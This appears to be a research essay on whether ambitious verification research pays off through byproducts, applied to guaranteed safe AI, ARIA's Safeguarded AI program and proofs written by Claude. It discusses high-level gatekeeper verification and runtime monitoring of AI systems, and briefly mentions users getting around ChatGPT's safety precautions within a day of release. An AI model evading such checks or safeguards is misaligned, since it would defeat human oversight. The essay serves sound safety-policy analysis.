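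That assumes they would have wanted to. Hoare distinguishes industrial researchers, who should solve the easiest parts of common problems, from pure scientists, who pursue ideals such as correctness "far beyond the current perceived needs of industry". Someone drawn to pure science might have turned to mathematics if program proof had not existed, and would have been no more likely to improve lint. A delay of zero to two years is therefore more plausible than five. Such a delay would roughly cancel the year or two that proof research may have gained for bug finders.

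## Survivorship bias in histories of research byproducts

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole class of projects only by those that left something behind. Histories of ML, Astrée and Z3 start from tools that people use and work backward to the research behind them. This is a sensible way to find out where a tool came from, but it leaves out the projects that left nothing. A funder deciding whether to pay for another ambitious project therefore can't use these histories to estimate how often such projects leave something useful.

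### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Here is an invented example. A field has had 50 research projects, of which 10 were grand and 40 were modest:

| Type of project | Projects | Left a useful tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Modest | 40 | 12 | 30% |

A historian who asks how many of the 15 tools came from grand projects gets 3, or 20%. A funder needs to know how many of the 10 grand projects left a tool, which is 3, or 30%, and how that compares with modest projects. The rate for modest projects is also 30%, so grand projects were no more likely to succeed. Someone who hears only about the three successful grand projects can't calculate these rates, and may well conclude that grand projects reliably produce tools.

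Either share can also change without the other. If there had been 100 grand projects and only the same three had left a tool, grand projects would still account for 20% of the tools, but their success rate would be 3%.

Most real tools have several ancestors, which further complicates the historian's share. Z3 owes something to a program verifier, to chip designers and to two logicians who wanted to work on Hilbert's tenth problem. If one ancestor with grand ambitions is enough to make a tool a byproduct of those ambitions, almost any sophisticated tool will qualify.

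The success rate doesn't account for cost. If each modest project in the example cost one unit and each grand project cost ten, the grand projects cost about 33 units per tool and the modest ones about 3.3.

Failed modest projects are probably harder to find than failed grand ones. Historians have studied SRI's unfinished operating system, PSOS, but an engineer who spends six months on a bug finder that no colleague adopts usually publishes nothing. A comparison that relies on published records may therefore overstate the success rate of modest projects more than that of grand ones.

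### What ten early verifiers left behind

Estimating the success rate requires a list of projects chosen without regard to their byproducts. Natarajan Shankar's survey *Automated Deduction for Verification* (2009) provides such a list of ten early verification systems.

The result depends on the rule for counting. Under a strict rule, which follows from the meaning of "byproduct", a system counts if people still use a particular language, program or method from it for work other than proving programs correct.

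| System | What it left | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| LCF | ML and its type inference; a family of theorem provers | Wide |
| Stanford Pascal Verifier | The Nelson–Oppen method | Wide, inside SMT solvers |
| Boyer–Moore | The theorem prover ACL2 | Specialists |
| HDM | Later SRI verifiers, including PVS | Specialists |
| STP | Shostak's method for combining solvers; PVS | Specialists |
| Gypsy | Models and proofs of secure systems | None known |
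| FDM | Specifications of secure systems | None known |
| Affirm | Work on defining data types by equations | None known |
| FOL | Ideas about programs that reason about their own reasoning | None known |
| Jovial Verifier | Experience with an Air Force programming language | None known |

Two of the ten, LCF and the Stanford Pascal Verifier, meet the strict rule. STP is borderline because Shostak's method influenced later solvers, but the usual design today draws more on Nelson and Oppen's work.

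A looser rule would also count proof tools that specialists still use, raising the total to five. According to Tech Design Forums' *Doc Formal*, engineers have used ACL2 and the descendants of LCF extensively to verify the parts of chips that do floating-point arithmetic, notably at AMD and Intel. This use is valuable, but it is closer to a small-scale version of the original ambition than to a byproduct.

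PVS (Prototype Verification System) is harder to assess, because an institution's account of its successes is a poor guide to how many people use them. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1995) describes PVS as the latest in a series of SRI verifiers and says that experience with flight-control designs strongly influenced it. SRI's *Formal software methods* calls it one of the world's most widely used software creation programs. That is very hard to believe, and SRI's own project page, *Prototype Verification System (PVS)*, calls it a research prototype.

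If past usefulness is enough to count, Gypsy and FDM bring the total to seven. Don Good's group at the University of Texas built Gypsy with money from the NSA. The lecture slides *Gypsy and the gve* (1999) say that designers of secure systems used it widely in the 1980s and early 1990s, until the NSA ended its support. Part of the demand came from government rules. The NCSC, the US computer security center, kept a list of verification tools that it recommended for the top-rated A1 systems, which few customers bought.

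Counting people as well would bring the total to eight, because David Musser, who worked on Affirm, later helped create the widely used C++ library of general-purpose containers and algorithms.

An admirer of program proof can therefore claim a success rate of 80%, and a critic 20%, without either getting a fact wrong. Although the strict rule misses some real benefits, it fits the question best because the dispute is about tools useful to people who don't prove programs correct.

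The ten systems are also not independent trials. HDM and STP both led to PVS. Good's group left the university to form a company, Computational Logic, where ACL2 also began. Gypsy's funding may therefore have helped ACL2, which the table lists as a success for Boyer and Moore.

Shankar selected the ten systems on his list. He works at SRI and helped design PVS, and several of the systems came wholly or partly from SRI. The list leaves out the verifiers that King and Deutsch had built by 1973. Adding them would lower the strict rate from 20% to 17%, unless one credits King's verifier with his later work on symbolic execution, which led to the testing tools that now use SMT solvers. A project that never produced a working system is unlikely to appear on any list. But FOL, which is on the list, was a proof-checker for AI research more than a program verifier, so its failure to leave a tool is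 weak evidence about the ambition to verify software.

Even without these problems, ten systems are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. No matching list of modest projects exists either. Lint, Coverity and Chaff are famous because they succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the bug finders and solvers of the same period that failed. The count is good evidence that most early verifiers left no widely used byproduct, but it can't show that modest projects did better.

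### How far back to look

Anyone who traces a tool's origins also has to decide how far back to go. This choice helped lead two American studies of the 1960s to nearly opposite conclusions about the value of research without a practical goal.

The Defense Department's Project Hindsight covered 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers examined each one for technology that its predecessor had lacked, then used documents and interviews to trace each advance back to the people responsible. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), describes 710 events, which it estimates to be a third to a half of those a more exhaustive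 search might have found.

Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, research to expand knowledge without an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, sponsored its own study. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations to their scientific origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a chemical technique that traps unstable molecules in a frozen gas. About 70% of the key events were "nonmission" research, which roughly corresponds to Hindsight's undirected science. The institute concluded that nonmission research had provided the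 origins of all five innovations.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the studies looked, though they also examined different things and classified research differently. Hindsight excluded everything before 1945. Engineers had essentially finished developing Hound Dog, one of the missiles it studied, by 1959, so the research counted for that missile could be at most 14 years old. Yet Hindsight's data showed that some results of undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for directed basic research.

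TRACES had no such cutoff, and its dates show how one would have changed the results. About 70% of the nonmission events had happened at least 20 years before the innovations appeared, compared with only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose an innovation depended on 100 events of each kind. A historian who looked back only 20 years would find 30 nonmission events and 62 mission-oriented ones, and would conclude that mission-oriented research had contributed about twice as much.

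Sherwin and Isenson, who led Hindsight, wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The final report also rules out any conclusion about the long-term value of such research.

Credit for SMT solvers also depends on how far back a history goes, and no particular number of years is correct. A history of the 20 years before Z3's publication in 2008 would mainly include the chip designers and AI researchers who improved SAT solving, along with a few verification researchers such as the builders of Simplify. Going back 30 years would add Nelson and Oppen and make program proof a major source. Going back 50 years would add Davis and Putnam's summer of work for the NSA, and a still longer history would give much of the credit to logicians who never saw a computer.

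### Failures that neither study examined

A more basic limitation of both Hindsight and TRACES is that they started from successes. Even if 95% of the events behind successful weapons were aimed at a defense need, the same could be true of unsuccessful weapons, so the figure doesn't show that aiming at a defense need makes research more likely to succeed.

Hindsight's final report acknowledges that the project studied only successes and had no control group, so its findings can't guarantee success to anyone who imitates the research environments it describes. It says failures were left out because they are extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never became operational but was "a most prolific source of useful technology".

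That is a fair description of the problem with early verifiers too. Navaho failed as a missile but was a useful source of parts and ideas, just as LCF led to ML even though it never made program proof normal. If failures can be productive, a history should record what each one left behind, as the count of ten verifiers is meant to do. Omitting them all hides both the failures that produced something useful and those that produced nothing.

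The Hindsight teams checked whether their results were repeatable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the larger set of events included about 90% of those in the smaller one. The distributions of funding sources and costs were almost the same. This agreement suggests that the teams worked carefully, but it can't show whether the choice of cases biased the results, because both teams studied the same successful torpedo and used the same 1945 cutoff.

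Each study also produced a result that suited its sponsor. The Defense Department found that it had paid for most of the knowledge it used, and the National Science Foundation found that innovation depended on the kind of research it funded. The choice of cases and period was enough to produce these results, without any falsification.

### NASA's claims of economic return

NASA went further and put a monetary value on its byproducts. It paid the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics to estimate how its research and development affected the American economy. *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976) estimated that a sustained $1 billion increase in NASA's research spending would raise the country's output by $23 billion by 1984, of which $21 billion would come from better technology and productivity.

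The General Accounting Office's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) accepted the study as useful exploratory research but found that it "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were as large as stated.

A later analysis supports the auditors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), written for Congress, reports that Chase had calculated a return of 14 to 1. When the firm repeated the analysis in 1980 with newer data covering a longer period, the effect of NASA's research on productivity was not statistically different from zero. A real effect could easily have gone undetected, because NASA's spending was small compared with the whole economy and many other things change productivity. But a method that gives a return of 14 to 1 with one set of data and no detectable effect with another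 can't support a claim about byproducts.

An earlier study, by the Midwest Research Institute in 1971, found a return of 7 to 1. It took the growth in national productivity, subtracted the parts due to capital, labor, education and a few other causes, and attributed the remainder to research. It then credited NASA with a share of this remainder in proportion to its share of research spending. The study would therefore have given NASA the same return even if none of its inventions had been used outside the space program.

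Patent counts avoid this problem, but the choice of denominator still matters. By 1979, companies had commercialized 54 of NASA's patents. That was about 27% of the little over 197 patents NASA had licensed to industry, but about 1.5% of the more than 3,500 it owned. The higher figure is useful to a company that wants to know how often licensed inventions are commercialized, but it leaves out every patent that no company licensed.

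A study of selected successes can be informative if it includes the costs. Mathematica, a consulting firm, estimated in 1975 that NASA's contribution to four technologies, including integrated circuits and gas turbine engines, would bring benefits of $7 billion over ten years. NASA's budget for that period was about $30 billion. The comparison is rough, since the benefits came from earlier spending and NASA had other byproducts. Still, even four very successful technologies did not come close to paying for the space program, which also had other purposes.

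Another firm, Mathtech, left out the cost of the original space research and counted only what companies spent to adapt it. It found returns ranging from 4:1 for a cardiac pacemaker to 340:1 for a zinc-rich coating. Leaving out the research cost is reasonable if NASA would have done the research anyway, because the byproducts are then a bonus. But anyone who uses byproducts to justify the research itself has to count its original cost.

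Hertzfeld, a former NASA chief economist, reviewed these studies in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, he concluded that nobody should try to put a single overall figure on the return to space research.

### When a few successes pay for everything

A defender of ambitious research could reply that success rates are the wrong measure, because the returns to research may be so skewed that one or two projects produce nearly all the value. If so, the famous successes account for most of the benefit, and a low success rate is not a concern.

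Suppose 100 grand projects cost 10 units each. Ninety-seven return nothing, two return 100 units each, and one returns 3,000. A hundred modest projects also cost 10 units each, and 30 of them return 50 units each.

| | Grand | Modest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3% | 30% |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total return | 3,200 | 1,500 |

The modest projects succeed ten times as often, but the grand ones return more than twice as much on average. An evaluator who examines ten grand projects at random has a 90% chance of missing the big success, and will usually conclude that grand projects lose money. In the other 10% of cases, the evaluator sees a return of at least 30 to 1, when the true average is 3.2 to 1. A sample of ten is therefore almost useless for estimating the average return of grand projects.

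Hindsight has the same weakness. Its planners wanted an index comparing the value of research with its cost but never produced one. They noted that a single advance often served many weapons, and that a weapon's improvement came from many advances working together. So the project counted events instead, and gave one as important as the transistor the same weight as a small improvement to a fuse.

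Some of its evidence also favors backing unlikely ideas. In at least four cases, researchers whose peers had rejected their idea had to move elsewhere and find new funding, but the idea eventually led to a dominant technology. The final report argues that a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have prevented these technologies from appearing.

This is a good argument for having more than one source of funding, but survivorship bias weakens it as an argument for funding unlikely ideas in general. Hindsight started from weapons that worked, so it could find the outsiders who had been right, but not those who left their colleagues, found new funding and turned out to be wrong. Funders should seek out such people if only a few of them failed, but should be much more careful if thousands did.

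Rough arithmetic suggests that the skewed-returns argument could apply to program verification. Suppose the ten early verifiers took 100 person-years each, at $200,000 per person-year in today's money, or $200 million in total. If the only benefit was that practical SMT solvers arrived five years sooner, the solvers would have to be worth $40 million a year more than their substitutes to repay the cost. The money was spent about 25 years before the benefit arrived, so at 5% interest the threshold rises to about $135 million a year. Large software companies depend on these solvers to find security holes and check chips, so the lower figure is easy to believe and the higher one is possible. A single byproduct could therefore have repaid the cost of all ten projects, including those that left no byproducts.

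But the threshold depends on how many years earlier the tools arrived because of the verifiers. If SMT solvers would have arrived only one year later without the verifiers, they would have to be worth about $680 million a year more than their substitutes. The most valuable tools are also often the ones that other people had the strongest reasons to build, so even if a few tools account for most of the value, the credit may be less concentrated.

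Modest projects can have skewed returns too. SAT solvers, whose development was driven mostly by chip design, are now at least as widely used as anything that came from a program verifier. Skewed returns favor grand projects only if their rare successes are larger, or are of a kind that nobody else was likely to produce. Separation logic and the Nelson–Oppen method are plausible examples of the second kind, but two examples chosen because they succeeded are weak evidence about a whole class of projects.

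Finally, past returns are averages, but a funder has to decide about the next project. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about federal research in general. Even if the ten early verifiers repaid their cost many times over, an eleventh might have added little, because the most useful methods had already been published by then.

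## What the precedent implies for guaranteed safe AI

Funders now face a similar decision about guaranteed safe AI, a family of research proposals even more ambitious than Hoare's. Hoare wanted proof that a program matches its specification, whereas supporters of guaranteed safe AI want mathematical guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Some of them think the work is worthwhile even if the strongest guarantees turn out to be impossible, and the history of program verification is the closest precedent for that argument.

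### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which sets out the proposal, argues that testing can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that people can audit.

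Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a water tank 100 cm deep, and the water is now at 70 cm. In the world model, the drain removes between 2 and 4 cm of water a minute. The specification is that the tank must not overflow in the next ten minutes. If the AI proposes to let in 6 cm a minute, the water could rise by 4 cm a minute and reach 110 cm, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If the AI proposes 4 cm a minute, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute and reaches 90 cm at worst, so the verifier accepts.

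Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its proposal. LCF used the same division of labor, so a faulty proof strategy could fail but could not produce a false theorem. But if the drain gets blocked, the accepted plan fills the tank to 110 cm despite its correct proof, because the model of the tank was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A plan with a proof of safety for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

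    (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, which take about six weeks at one step an hour. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't establish that.

The proposal doesn't require perfection in every component. It grades each of them on a scale:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
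|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

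According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers know how much of the system's possible behavior they have not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is certain to hold if the world model is correct. A formal proof that failure is impossible under the world model also counts as level 9.

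Results well below the top of these scales can still be useful. The paper's more modest examples include translating old C code into Rust with a proof that the program still does the same thing, and building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple launched, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

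In November 2025 ARIA announced that it was dropping an £18 million award for specialized machine learning because AI had improved faster than it had expected. In an interview with the agency, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". In the terms used here, he had concluded that this part of the program was redundant, and ARIA acted on his conclusion before awarding the money.

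ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as program director, and he became a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. It would build and demonstrate open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software and models.

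By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was funding eight security projects with £22 million. Their targets range from systems containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA was also accepting proposals for new awards, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists at £2.5–3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they verify.

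ARIA changed course because AI had become so capable that parts of the original plan seemed unnecessary or too late. Its reason differed from that of the US Defense Department, which had given up on proving code by 1985 because proof was too slow.

### Why partial success might be enough

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's program, argued that guaranteed safe AI is worth setting as a goal even if nobody can reach it. Replying to a critic who thought supporters were promising failure rates of 0%, he pointed out that a specification can allow some probability of harm. He said supporters would also accept a method of calculating that probability if they knew how quickly its answers became accurate. He added that an ambitious goal is "extremely valuable" if people define clearly what reaching it would mean. Even if the most advanced version is impossible, he thinks it gives researchers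 a useful way to assess current approaches.

The graded scales support his argument. Someone who claims that an AI system is safe can use them to say what kind of evidence the claim rests on. But Dalrymple and colleagues had already published the scales in 2024, so researchers can use them whether or not anyone spends another £59 million. His argument is therefore a much better reason to state the ambition than to run a large program to pursue it.

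Ammann (2026) made a more concrete case in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She observed that AI can now find security flaws that survived decades of expert review, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws, but attackers can exploit each flaw until the fix is installed. A proof that a program never writes outside its memory rules out a whole class of flaws at once. She conceded that formal methods are still used mainly by specialists, and attributed this largely to the labor they require, which AI may now supply.

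None of this depends on a guarantee for powerful AI. A verified network firewall would protect a power station even if the program produced nothing else.

Partial proofs are useful in ordinary software too. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares verification to a ratchet. Suppose programmers prove that an encryption program always gives the correct output. They later learn that attackers can deduce the secret key from how long the program takes to run, so they change the code and prove that it always takes the same time. If they keep the first proof up to date, they know the change has not broken anything that proof covered. This is a good argument for incomplete specifications. The comparison works less well for an AI system that could do irreversible harm, because there may be no chance to add the missing property afterwards.

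### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, accepts that formal verification is useful for software but doubts that it can provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a symbolic description of the physical world precise enough for such guarantees.

One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used a formal tool to check part of the onboard computer system, but this gave no assurance about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and about half of these missions have failed. If software causes a fifth of the failures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. That is far from a guarantee, as Dickson says, but most engineers would welcome the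 improvement. The example therefore weakens the case for guaranteed safety more than the case for the byproducts.

He also considers a machine that must refuse to make dangerous DNA. He argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating its effects on the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A machine could instead refuse to make anything on a list of known pathogens, which requires no model of the body. But it would not protect against pathogens that aren't on the list, and new ones designed by an AI may be the most worrying kind.

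Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper but is not among its authors. He objects that supporters of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood systems when arguing that it is feasible, but about general AI systems that deal with people and language when arguing that it is important. He doubts that anyone can specify and verify important safety properties for these general systems, and he wants to see a demonstration.

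His criticism of runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates, seems less convincing. He likes such monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. In the water tank example, however, the guarantee holds only while the drain removes between 2 and 4 cm a minute. A sensor on the drain can check this rate and shut off the flow if it leaves that range.

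Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is a serious problem for the argument from byproducts. A verified firewall would show that proof works in a closed system, which he doesn't dispute, but it would be poor evidence that anyone can verify a general AI system. On this view, better software security may be an excellent thing to fund, but it isn't an AI safety agenda, and funders should not spend money meant for AI safety on it.

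In its funding call, ARIA (2026) argues that if proof removes some of the weaknesses attackers can use, defenders can focus their limited resources on the rest. This would benefit AI safety because some of the attackers will be AI systems or people using them. Verified software could also help contain an AI agent. However, neither benefit makes the AI's own goals or advice safer, and a hospital's gain from fewer software failures has little to do with AI safety. A funder therefore has to decide which benefits count before adding up the byproducts.

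Since 2026, ARIA's security projects have arguably stopped being byproducts, because the agency chose them and pays for them directly. They should therefore compete with other ways to improve software security.

### What the byproducts must be worth

Suppose a guaranteed safe AI program costs 100 units and has a 5% chance of a result worth 1,000. If it fails, it leaves byproducts worth B. The expected value of success is 50, so the program breaks even when

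    50 + 0.95 × B = 100

which gives B ≈ 53. If the program fails, its byproducts must be worth a little over half of what it cost.

Breaking even isn't enough if the funder has a better option. Suppose that spending the same 100 units on building practical tools directly would give a net return of 30. To match this, the ambitious program has to satisfy

    50 + 0.95 × B = 130

so B must be about 84.

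The program gets credit only for value that would not have arisen without it, the same measure used for the older tools. Suppose it produces a verified tool worth 20 units a year more than its substitutes. The tool must arrive about 2.6 years sooner than it otherwise would for the program to break even, and 4.2 years sooner for the program to match direct tool-building.

A funder who cares only about AI safety should discount the byproducts further. If a third of their value comes from making AI safer, the byproducts must add about 158 units of value in total to break even and 253 to match the alternative. This assumes that the 1,000 and the 30 already measure only safety benefits.

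The result depends heavily on the chance of success. At 10% the program breaks even without any byproducts, and at 1% the byproducts must be worth 91. Supporters and critics disagree about this chance, so the calculation can't settle their dispute. Someone who puts it at 1% needs very good evidence about the byproducts to justify the program, while at 15% the byproducts hardly need discussing.

The example counts byproducts separately only if the program fails, and the figure of 1,000 includes everything the program achieves if it succeeds. It also assumes that direct tool-building returns 30 after excluding tools that companies would have built anyway. A fair comparison has to exclude such tools from the returns of both options. If companies are about to build most of the practical tools themselves, direct tool-building may be the worse choice.

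### Old delays and short timelines

Several of the older byproducts took decades to become useful. Nelson and Oppen published their method for combining solvers 29 years before Z3 appeared, and the first report on widening came out 26 years before work on Astrée began. ARIA's program is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists as one of its open questions whether the most advanced AI models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

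A byproduct that arrives after the most dangerous period can't help with AI safety. Suppose a tool would be worth 100 units to AI safety if it were available today, and each year there is a 10% chance that it becomes too late for the tool to matter. Its expected value is 73 if it arrives in three years and 5 if it arrives in 28 years. The loss from delay is smaller for benefits outside AI safety, since a hospital can still use a verified program in 2055.

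But part of the old delay had causes that no longer apply. The solvers of the 1970s needed faster computers and better search methods. Today's researchers have both, and AI can do much of the programming. The delay was also sometimes shorter. ML, for example, spread beyond Edinburgh in less than ten years. A program that builds directly on existing tools could produce useful byproducts within a few years. New mathematics for describing the physical world may take much longer, and companies are least likely to fund that part.

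### Companies that want verified code

Few customers wanted verified systems in the 1980s, but demand for security is much stronger now, and some companies are developing proof technology. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviewed Leonardo de Moura, a vice president at Amazon's cloud computing business who helped build Z3 and later created the proof language Lean. Two security firms, Zellic and V12, are working together on methods for verifying x86 machine code.

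Commercial demand has two opposite effects on the credit a program can earn. It makes a tool more valuable, because more people will use it, but it also means the program brings the tool forward by fewer years. Suppose demand raises a tool's yearly value from 20 to 60 units but cuts the program's lead from five years to one. The program's credit then falls from 100 units to 60.

The second effect probably dominates for tools that help programmers prove familiar properties of ordinary code. Security firms and AI companies can see what these tools are for and have the money to build them. Ammann's plan also includes work with less obvious customers, such as a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. She compares the most ambitious form of this language to the relational model, Edgar Codd's 1970 theory for organizing data, which later database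 software depended on. The plan also includes work on certificates that let one organization trust another's proof without seeing private information.

These are closer to the kind of idea Clancy thought most at risk, because its importance may not be obvious until much later. This also makes it hard for ARIA to tell a neglected idea from a bad one.

### Proofs written by AI

The biggest difference from the 1970s is that AI can now write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

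The method began with tests that already existed. In fuzzing, an automated tool feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the work went as follows:

1. The researchers automatically turned each fuzzing test into a formal specification, which says that the program never crashes on any input of up to 64 megabytes.
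2. Claude wrote a proof for the compiled program in the language of Rocq, a proof checker.
3. Where the attempt revealed an error, Claude also prepared a fix. It found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

Testing could never cover every possible 64-megabyte input, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions, and its proof took about 600,000 lines. People don't have to read such a proof, because a proof checker verifies it. Proofs of this length are now a practical way to find bugs, though DeMillo and his colleagues ridiculed the idea of a proof a thirtieth as long, at 20,000 lines.

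Other results from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about the entire run of a Linux program. The proof covers the program's machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

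These results show that the shortage of skilled labor that had held back verification since the 1970s is becoming much less important, but verification still needs a specification. The property that Claude proved in most of the libraries is much weaker than full functional correctness, and it was easy to state because programmers had already written the tests. No comparable collection of tests defines what it means for an AI system not to harm anyone.

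Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a similar limit in *The proof is in the spec*. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalize some of the company's own code and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show the rest of the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but their view fits the results.

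For guaranteed safe AI, making proofs easier to produce mainly improves the verifier. How much this raises the chance of success depends on whether the verifier was the main obstacle. Suppose that success requires a good verifier, a good world model and a good specification, and that the chances of getting each are independent. If those chances were initially 20%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance was 5%. Raising the verifier's chance to 90% raises the overall chance to 22.5%, and the program is worth funding even without byproducts. If the chances were instead 80%, 25% and 25%, the overall chance was again 5%, but even a perfect verifier raises it only to 6.25%. The byproducts would still have to be worth 40 for the program to break even.

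Dickson's objections imply something like the second set of numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can also help with the other two components, for example by writing models that people can read and finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. They add that any AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could audit them. An AI may also need an accurate model of only one weakness to cause harm, while a guarantee has to cover every weakness.

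AI-written proofs also weaken the argument that byproducts justify an ambitious program. In 2024 it was plausible that such a program would bring automated proof several years sooner. By late 2026 AI companies had developed much of that capability themselves, as Dalrymple had predicted when ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award.

Claude's proofs give some support to long-term research. Claude could write them only because other people had spent decades developing proof languages and reliable checkers, which few people besides specialists used until recently. This late benefit is larger than people would have estimated in 2015, which suggests that any list of an ambition's byproducts may be incomplete. However, mathematicians wanted proof checkers too, so the hope of fully correct software deserves only part of the credit.

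### How the four answers change the decision

The next table uses the same invented program, which costs 100 units and has a 5% chance of a result worth 1,000. Its only byproduct is a tool worth 20 units a year more than its substitutes.

| Answer | When the tool arrives | Byproduct value if the program fails | Expected net return | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Never without the program; 20 years of use | 400 | +330 | None |
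| Acceleration | 5 years sooner | 100 | +45 | None |
| Acceleration | 2 years sooner | 40 | −12 | 6.3% |
| Redundancy | At the same time | 0 | −50 | 10% |
| Delay | 1 year later | −20 | −69 | 11.8% |

Whether the program accelerates a tool by two years or five matters more than whether it causes a small delay or has no effect. A five-year acceleration would beat direct tool-building, which returns 30. The estimate for practical SMT solvers was also about five years, but applying that figure here is risky because AI research moves much faster than verification research did in the 1980s, which makes a five-year acceleration much harder to achieve.

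Work on guaranteed safe AI seems most likely to be redundant for tools that prove ordinary properties of code, or to speed up their development by a year or two, because several companies are already building them. It could more plausibly speed up the mathematics of world models and tools that help people check specifications by several years. Companies may need these too, but proofs have only just become easy enough to produce that the lack of such mathematics and tools is what limits progress.

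The program could cause delay if it hired people who would otherwise have been making AI safer in more direct ways. Few people are experts in formal methods, and fewer still also understand machine learning. The risk is lower if most recruits would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI safety, such as verifying financial software.

It is hard to believe that the pursuit of guaranteed safe AI is necessary for any of the tools now in development. That would require an idea that no company, mathematician or AI system would otherwise find within about 20 years.

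### Making byproducts more likely

A program can improve its chances by concentrating on work that nobody else is likely to do. ARIA's own criteria require its programs to pursue capabilities that are unlikely to come about without its help. What companies are likely to do changes quickly, so ARIA would have to keep checking whether its help is still needed. Its decision to cancel the £18 million award is a good model. The same check might lead ARIA to drop some targets in the current security projects that an AI company would verify within a year anyway.

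Each component should also be useful to people who don't want a full guarantee. A tool for finding gaps in a specification could help an engineer who only plans to test the system, much as Microsoft's programmers used assertions without proving anything. Wayne complained that most languages support either full verification or none. A research program that repeated this mistake would produce little of practical use if its main goal failed.

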